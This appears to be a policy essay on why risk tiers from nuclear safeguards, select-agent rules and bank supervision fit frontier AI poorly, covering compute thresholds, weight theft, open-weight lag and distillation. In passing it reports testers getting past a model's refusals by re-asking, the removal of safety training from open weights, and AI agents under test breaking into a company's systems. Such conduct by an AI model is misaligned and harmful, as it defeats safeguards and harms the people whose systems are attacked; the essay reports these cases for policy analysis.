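# Why Risk Tiers Built for Nuclear Material, Pathogens and Banks Fit Frontier AI Poorly

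## How the three precedents sort risk, and the tiers AI law already uses

A risk tier is a class in a graded scheme of regulation. Everything in a tier carries the same duties, and higher tiers carry stricter ones. Governments have used such schemes for decades. Nuclear inspectors grade material by kind and mass, American health and agriculture officials list dangerous pathogens by name, and bank supervisors grade banks largely by size. Since 2023, governments have begun to sort AI models into tiers too. Some proposals go further and would have a government, or an international body under a treaty, license frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A company would then need permission before training or releasing one. People who draft these proposals often model them on the nuclear, biological or banking scheme, so it matters whether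 tiers that work in those fields can also work for frontier AI.

### What a tier needs

Risk tiers need a trigger, someone to measure it, and duties that grow heavier from one tier to the next. The trigger is the measurable fact that places something in a tier, such as its weight in kilograms, its name on a list, or its assets in dollars. The regulated party can do the measuring itself if an outsider can check the figure afterwards.

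Regulators rarely assign risk tiers by measuring the danger itself, because no instrument can measure how likely a bomb, an outbreak or a banking panic is. They use a proxy instead, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the risk. Setting the threshold low enough to catch more of the dangerous cases also brings in more harmless ones. Regulators accept these errors because companies can work out in advance which rules they will face, and because a count leaves less to argue about than a judgement does.

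*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for AI risk. They argue that it rises with a model's capability, takes little effort to calculate, and is hard to game, because cutting compute generally produces a weaker model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the computers, can verify it without learning trade secrets. It also rises with the cost of training, so small firms tend to fall below the threshold without a special exemption.

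They also concede that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm". A compute threshold therefore catches some harmless models and may miss some harmful ones. They conclude that it should act as a first filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, and that tests of each model should then determine which safety measures its developer must take.

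In the nuclear scheme, the mass of a given material determines both whether it needs guarding and how heavily. According to Heim and Koessler, a count of operations can identify which models need safeguards but cannot determine how strict those safeguards should be. A licensing authority that copied the whole nuclear scheme would therefore be using the count for a purpose that its own defenders say it cannot serve.

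### Nuclear material, pathogens and banks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, which *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, defines by quoting the agency's glossary as the approximate amount of material for which nobody can exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, and sets the figure at 25 kg in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) and 75 kg in anything less enriched. In reactor fuel enriched to 4%, 75 kg of uranium-235 means nearly two tonnes of uranium. These figures, published in the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), allow for material lost in processing and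 differ from critical masses, the amounts that sustain a chain reaction.

The duties depend on the kind of material as well as its mass. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within about a month if the material could go into a weapon almost directly, and within a year if it would first need enrichment. Inspectors do this by comparing the operator's records with what they weigh and sample, a method known as material accountancy. States use a separate scale to decide how material must be guarded. Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium falls in Category I, the strictest of three, and guards must watch it and stay in close communication with response forces.

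The United States runs two schemes for pathogens. One, the select agent list, governs who may hold them. It names several dozen microbes and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or its counterpart at the Department of Agriculture before it can possess one. The FBI screens each person who will have access, and federal inspectors visit the laboratory. A subset of the list, called Tier 1, requires further checks on the reliability of staff. Whether an agent is regulated depends on whether the list names it. A laboratory may keep a small amount of a listed toxin without registering, but any amount of a listed microbe requires registration, because microbes can multiply.

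Biosafety levels govern how people work with a pathogen once they have it. BSL-1 covers microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, which scientists can handle on an open bench. BSL-4 covers agents such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in air-supplied suits or through sealed cabinets in an isolated laboratory. The level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories could run routine diagnostic tests on patient samples at BSL-2, but they had to grow the virus at BSL-3.

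Regulators sort banks into tiers by their balance sheets. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress put bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in total assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 it raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to companies with at least $100 billion. Banks above the threshold face stress tests, in which supervisors check whether they would survive a severe recession, and tougher rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The top tier consists of about thirty global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The Financial Stability Board, whose members include central banks, finance ministries and supervisors, publishes the list every year. It scores banks on size and other factors, and banks with higher scores must hold more extra capital.

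The 2018 change shows that a dollar threshold is a political choice. Congress raised the figure fivefold in eight years, though banks had not become correspondingly safer. The IAEA's 8 kg figure is based far more on physics.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, using enormous amounts of text, images and other data, so that the model's outputs improve. Engineers count the arithmetic involved in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and they write the counts as powers of ten because they are so large.

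Heim and Koessler estimate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full rated speed. At that rate, ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach 10²⁶, the two thresholds on which most AI law now relies. Heim and Koessler also estimate that training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2010.

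A trained model's weights are a computer file. Running the model means passing a question through the weights to get an answer, which takes computing power called inference compute. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Many developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run without asking the developer.

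Fine-tuning is further training after the main run, typically on a smaller and more specialised set of data. It can bring out abilities that the original model lacked or did not show. Heim and Koessler say it usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main run, and took 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would still count only the main run, because research on how capability grows with compute covers that run alone, the extra compute is small, and nobody could keep the total current when many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model. This reasoning is sound for 2024, but it depends on fine-tuning continuing to use little compute relative to the main run. Lawmakers in Brussels and three American states have chosen to count the later training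 as well.

### AI tiers in law, December 2026

The European Union has the most developed scheme. Its AI Act sets two tiers for general-purpose models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has given a rough guide to which models fall in the lower one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission looks for at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, and competence across a wide range of tasks. The Commission accepts that some models below the compute threshold may qualify and some above it may not.

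The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, regulators presume that a model belongs there once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider may contest this. The Commission can also move a model up, whether or not it has crossed that threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit). These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The EU tier thus combines a numerical threshold with a discretionary power, as the Federal Reserve's does.

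The EU amended the Act in 2026, chiefly to postpone other parts of it. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the consolidated text of that day keeps the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission must revise the threshold when technology makes that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged a revision, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on the market before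 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

In the United States the binding law is state law. California moved first, with Senate Bill 53 of September 2025, and its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has become the template. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains one. Those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties. The legislature was concerned with single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack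 or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined the companies it covered by their spending on compute (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the legislature then aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It now uses the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois copied both figures in Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety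 Measures Act*). It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two laws does (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

| Law | Lower tier | Higher tier | What the higher tier adds | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model; 10²³ FLOP as a rough guide | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption), or a Commission decision | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, mitigation of systemic risk, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
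| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, fine-tuning included | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework that the developer must follow, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on internal use | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | From 1 January 2027 |
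| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The lower tiers impose few duties. In the EU, a provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. In the three states, a developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious safety incidents (within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two) and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois set civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. Smaller companies therefore face little penalty for failing to report.

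Few models fall under the state laws today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful above 10²⁶ operations and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. On the firm's reading, the laws cover any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can use.

These tiers are triggered by a number, much like a mass in kilograms in the older ones. The weakness is that in all three states the developer works out whether its own training run passed 10²⁶ operations. New York and Illinois require a disclosure statement giving the company's name, addresses, owners and contact persons, but not the compute figure, although the agencies may ask for more. California's legislators evidently saw the difficulty. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every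 year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and to prefer simple ones that a developer can apply before training and outsiders can verify. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make as it puts the law into practice.

The IAEA sets the amount of plutonium that is too much for a country to lose track of. Under the three state laws, by contrast, each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capability and writes down how it will respond when a model reaches them, and the state holds it to both. The statutory tier therefore determines which developers must have a safety plan, but the developers sort their own models by hazard.

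None of these rules amounts to licensing, though New York's and Illinois's come closest. Both states bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file, but the agency does not have to judge the model safe first. Federal officials, by contrast, can refuse to let a laboratory hold anthrax. The EU's power to restrict a model's access to the market is stronger than the states' filing requirement, but a provider does not need the Commission's approval to launch.

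Because of the revenue threshold, a start-up with billions in investors' money and hardly any sales could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ FLOP and stay in the lower tier. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that additional legislation may then be needed.

There is no binding tier at the federal level. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that states later used, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the current federal approach as largely voluntary. He lists several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and ways to shut down a dangerous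 system, but none has become law.

### Five properties behind the older tiers

The nuclear, biological and banking triggers work because of facts about plutonium, anthrax and banks that no legislature created. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a kilogram in one vault cannot also be in another. The mass needed for a bomb is stable enough for a treaty to rely on for decades. Civilian and weapons uses of nuclear material can also be partly separated, since most power reactors run on uranium enriched far below what a weapon needs. Scientists knew in advance that a listed pathogen was dangerous, usually because it had already made people ill. Banking risk is contained in an institution with a balance sheet, a head office and managers whom a supervisor can summon.

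Each of these is in doubt for an AI model. Its weights are a file that can be copied perfectly, and its developer may learn what it can do only after training it. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as methods improve. The same weights can help both a chemistry student and a poisoner, and once a developer has published them, no single institution holds the risk.

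## Counting and guarding: fissile material and model weights

Nuclear safeguards rely on the fact that stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall, which inspectors can find later even if they cannot watch every pipe and vault. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Anyone who wants to license weights the way governments license plutonium has to find something else for inspectors to check.

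### The material balance

Under material accountancy, the operator of a plant and the IAEA's inspectors draw up a separate balance for each area where they can measure everything that enters and leaves. The figure they want is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added since, Y is everything removed, and PE is the measured stock at the end. The sum in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there if the records are right. Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should end the year with 110 kg. If the measured stock is 109 kg, the MUF is 1 kg and the operator has to explain it.

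In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, inspectors can count the items, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other result means something is wrong, even if it is only a bookkeeping error. Plants that handle powders and liquids in bulk almost never reach zero, because every measurement carries some error and material sticks to the equipment. *Unsafeguardable*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington think tank, describes these plants as the hardest for the IAEA to safeguard.

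### Miller's reprocessing plant

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what accountancy could detect at the large plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. The plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's standard for measurement error at such plants was about 1%, which at Rokkasho would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

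Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Lyman (2005) re-examined Miller's case in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*. The smallest loss that accountancy can be expected to detect is 3.29 times the measurement uncertainty times the amount of plutonium processed between inventories. The factor of 3.29 comes from the IAEA's advisers, who said in the 1970s that inspectors should catch a real diversion about 95% of the time and raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time.

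Even if nobody has stolen anything, a typical error of 80 kg will scatter the annual MUF on both sides of zero. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors have to let pass any shortage below about 132 kg, which is 1.645 times 80. A theft of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, since the errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to add to it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 132 kg larger, or about 263 kg in total, which is 33 significant quantities. (Lyman prints Miller's result as 246 kg, which would fit a plant handling 7.5 tonnes a year.) On the same assumptions, a theft of one significant quantity, 8 kg, would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing has been stolen.

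More frequent inventories help because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. Monthly inventories would reduce the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities, and a full inventory generally requires stopping the plant and cleaning it out. An older study from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also concluded that inspectors would need some additional capability to meet the detection goals at plants handling 8 to 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. In practice the IAEA adds its own seals, cameras and instruments at such plants, so Miller's figure describes what counting alone can detect.

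This difficulty arose at a Japanese plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, where the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the sealed handling boxes, but measurements of the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. According to Lyman, the operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing the boxes, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

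Lyman's other striking case shows that accountancy can detect a loss even when it is slow. For months before April 2005, a broken pipe at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, leaked a solution holding about 190 kg of plutonium into a part of the plant where nobody saw it. Several of the safety instruments were faulty. The first warning came eight months after the leak began, when the staff who kept the plutonium accounts found that the amount measured on arrival no longer matched the amount customers had shipped. Lyman presents this as a failure, which it was by the IAEA's one-month goal. Still, the accountants found the loss, because the plutonium was gone from the place where the records put it.

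### Copying a file

A developer with one file of model weights starts the year with one copy, receives and ships none, and ends the year with one copy, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. If an intruder copies the file in June, every term in the equation stays the same and the MUF is still zero, no matter how many times the theft is repeated. Measurement error does not cause this failure, because software can check that a file is unaltered down to the last bit, which is far more precise than any measurement of plutonium in a tank.

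The nuclear equation can account for new material, including plutonium that a reactor creates as it runs, provided the operator reports it. A copy of the weights is also new stock, but only the person who made it is in a position to report it. Unreported plutonium must have come either from a declared plant, whose accounts will have a gap, or from a secret one, which needs a source of uranium and may be detected. Afina and Lewis (2023) stress the chance of detection in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House. They note that routine inspections can pick up the signatures of bomb materials from tiny traces, and that AI has no equivalent because it is essentially software. They conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for it.

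Developers can keep logs instead, recording every time someone opens the weights file and how much data leaves the building. Good developers should do this, and it may well catch a thief in the act. But an intruder who controls the computers may be able to alter the logs. If an operator falsifies plutonium records, inspectors can still check them by weighing the material at the next inventory. There is no equivalent measurement for a file, so a doctored log looks the same as a clean one.

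Model weights are small by the standards of modern networks. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A lawful download of a published model that size takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, on a 10 gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary in a data centre. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, a venture investor who writes about the AI market. At one byte each, it would take 37 minutes to download in the data centre, or a little over six hours on a fast home line of 1 gigabit per second, and would fit on a single drive.

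A developer can slow a thief by capping outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, the one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to transfer, which gives the guards a chance to notice. The security levels that some experts propose for weights rely partly on such limits. A cap is a form of guarding, like a vault door, and it works only until the first complete copy is outside.

Anyone with a copy of the model still needs hardware to run it. A model the size of Kimi K3 will not run on a laptop, and many people cannot afford a server full of AI chips. They can rent one, though, and the hardware barrier drops with time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier models of a year earlier or less (*Open-weight models*, a running list of findings).

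Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy often object that AI is digital and hard to detect. Hatz accepts this difference but thinks the comparison is still worth making, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Several of the proposals she covers would control chips instead of weights, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

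### Publication is final

Model weights are harder to get when they have to be stolen than when the developer has posted the file on a public website, as with open-weight models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, sets out what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, filter dangerous requests, ban customers, repair its safeguards when someone finds a way round them, and withdraw the model. All of this depends on controlling access, and AISI writes that once the weights are public, "these options are lost permanently". In principle, a model trained to refuse harmful requests still does so after release, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training with little effort. DeepSeek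 V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Governments sometimes take back nuclear material. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, which had inherited it from the Soviet Union. By contrast, a developer who asked everyone to delete a published model could not know who had complied. A comparison of AI with nuclear weapons in War on the Rocks, a defence and security journal, cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world that resembles the public release of a general-purpose capability.

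A regulator therefore cannot effectively move a model to a stricter tier once its weights are public. A bank that outgrows its tier takes on new duties the following year. If the government adds a microbe to the select agent list, a laboratory that holds it has to register, hand the microbe over or destroy it. But if testers find an alarming ability in an open-weight model six months after release and the regulator moves the model up a tier, the developer can publish a warning and stop hosting the file, but the new duties cannot restrict the copies people have already downloaded. Something close to this happened in October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could write working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 was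 already public by then.

Publishing weights can still be the right choice. AISI lists several benefits: users can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, they can rely on it to stay the same, and researchers can study the weights directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. A critic in the same article thinks the value to defenders is overstated, since attackers can adapt in a week and a hospital cannot. The two sides mostly disagree about how dangerous present models are. If a model can do serious harm, though, its publisher can withhold it only before release.

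### How far open weights lag

Measurements suggest that open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. If so, governments have only months to act on a new ability in a closed model before anyone can download something similar. If the gap were years, regulators could wait for testers to study each new ability before acting.

| Measured by | Published | What they compared | Lag behind closed models |
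|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 the open models trailed by 8 points, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

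AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. At every level, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. It adds that when a model stalls, one cannot tell from the record whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the cyber rows of the table do not make a trend, even though the lag appears to shrink and then grow again.

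A lag in months can also mislead when the frontier jumps. It measures how long ago closed models were as capable as open ones are now, which gives little indication of how much stronger the closed ones have become since. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its lag figures do not predict whether open models will follow. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results. On 41 real flaws from Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, averaged 76.2%. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Yet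 Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which GLM-5.2 had not come close to doing.

The general figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot have trained on, and found that the gap was almost twice as long on the private ones. If the same is true of Epoch AI's index, its four-month gap should be closer to eight months.

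Even eight months is short for a licensing system. The leading open-weight models in these tests all come from Chinese companies, which an American licence would not bind unless they needed something from the United States. A rule that kept a dangerous ability inside closed American models would therefore delay its spread by perhaps half a year. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. This is a sensible use of the delay, but a more modest goal than that of IAEA inspectors, who hope to raise the alarm before a state can finish a bomb.

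### Distillation

A developer can copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Since early 2026, American developers have been accusing Chinese competitors of distilling American models.

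In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, between 22 April and 5 June 2026, to operators connected with Alibaba in a later letter to American lawmakers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) listed distillation among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company had disrupted since December 2025. By September, according to a news story carried by the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories and traced more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

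By the letter's figures, the operators used more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days, so each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or some 26 a day. This is hard to spot because a programmer who works with Claude all day could easily send that many. Each answer was sold to an account that looked like a customer's, so an audit of exchanges would have found nothing missing. The developer has to notice a pattern across thousands of accounts, which is closer to how banks look for fraud than to how the IAEA looks for plutonium. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that foreign developers have also been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, so some copying involves no suspicious account.

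The US government has backed the accusation. A 2026 joint warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, pursued "likely with Chinese government awareness".

These claims need some care because they come from companies that lose business to the copies and from a government competing with China, and China rejects them. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American companies are themselves widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. The agencies' warning states that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5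 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch AI dates to August and September 2025. Some of this discrepancy may be careless drafting. Even if every count of exchanges is right, the counts measure how much was asked, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much ability the answers passed on.

Tests of Kimi K3 suggest that the copying is partial, because the model does well on general benchmarks and badly on hacking. The Decoder suggests this may be because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so distillers rarely get answers to them. There are several other possible explanations, including that Moonshot may have put less work into hacking skills. If The Decoder is right, the filters on a closed model both stop customers from misusing an ability and keep that ability out of the copies. Anthropic was more pessimistic in its letter, and argued that the Alibaba campaign would help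 Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of Mythos Preview sooner.

### How biologists gave up counting

Laboratories faced the copying problem long before AI developers did, because microbes multiply. A researcher can take an unnoticeably small drop from a vial of anthrax bacteria, grow it in a flask, and return the vial looking unchanged.

A 2009 inventory at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, showed how unreliable a count of pathogen samples can be. The year before, the FBI had concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before prosecutors could charge him and some scientists still doubt the case against him. In February 2009, after a check turned up vials of a virus that the institute's database did not list, its commander suspended most research and ordered a complete inventory.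 Staff searched more than 300 freezers and refrigerators over about four months and found more than 9,200 samples, including Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria, that were missing from a database of roughly 66,000. Most were old working stock left by scientists who had retired or moved on.

In nuclear accounting terms, the MUF was negative, because the freezers held more vials than the database listed. That was embarrassing, but it was not evidence of theft. Officers at the institute thought theft very unlikely but admitted that they could not rule it out, and they could not have done so even if every vial had matched the database.

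Later that year a committee of the US National Research Council, in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, advised the government against requiring laboratories to count vials. The committee wrote that such counts are unreliable because microbes replicate, that they give a false sense of security, and that laboratories should instead control who has access to the stocks. American rules still require laboratories to inventory what they keep in long-term storage, but they rely mainly on registering laboratories and vetting the people who work in them.

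Vetting people is an imperfect safeguard, as the Ivins case suggests if the FBI was right about him. He had worked at the institute for decades with the Army's approval. Still, vetting is the part of the biological scheme that transfers most directly to closed weights. A developer can limit how many employees can reach the file, check their backgrounds, and require two of them to approve any transfer.

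Guarding does nothing for open weights, which are available to the whole public. The nearest biological parallel is an agent that many laboratories already hold, and the history of smallpox shows what recalling one involves. After the disease disappeared, the World Health Organization persuaded laboratories around the world to destroy their stocks or send them to one of two sites, in the United States and the Soviet Union. It had to rely on each country's word. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of the virus that apparently dated from the 1950s. Smallpox was still an easier case than open weights, because few laboratories held the virus, hardly anyone wanted to keep it, and growing it took skill and equipment. Popular open-weight models have far more holders, who have good reasons to keep them, and copying one takes no skill.

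### Weights as exports

The United States has tried once to control weights as if they were goods. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with exports of advanced chips, but it also added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list of controlled exports and required a licence to send them to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which California, New York and Illinois have since adopted.

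Open-weight models were outside the rule. American export law generally does not cover published information, and the department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. There is a good argument for this, since little is gained by refusing a foreign buyer a closed model when the same buyer can download a better one. But it made the scope of the control depend on what other people published, because each time a company in any country released a stronger open-weight model, more closed models would have dropped out of the licensing requirement.

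The rule also put the fewest restrictions on published weights, which are the hardest to control. A developer that kept its weights on guarded servers needed permission to send them to a data centre abroad, but it could publish them to the whole world without asking. A nuclear rule built this way would require a licence to move plutonium between vaults but none to leave it in a public place. In fairness to the department, a licence can bind only someone who still controls the item, and the rule stopped applying where that control ended. But it required no review at the point of publication, when the department could still have refused the developer permission.

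The Commerce Department under President Trump announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The department objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by placing them in a second tier for chips, so the decision is little evidence of whether licensing weights could have worked. The White House has since set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models before release. According to The Next Web, it covers closed models but so far reportedly excludes open ones.

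## Knowing the hazard in advance: named pathogens and untested models

A licensing authority that reviewed models before release would have to judge them before almost anyone outside the company had used them. Officials who regulate pathogens rarely face this problem, because a microbe has usually made people or animals ill by the time it reaches them. They decide how strictly to control it after doctors have already seen its effects.

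### How a microbe gets onto the list

US officials consider adding an organism to the select agent list only after scientists have named it and studied how it causes disease and which drugs or vaccines work against it. The SARS coronavirus killed nearly 800 people in 2003, and the government listed it in 2012. Officials did not list the virus behind the Covid-19 pandemic, although in 2021 they added certain laboratory hybrids of the two viruses.

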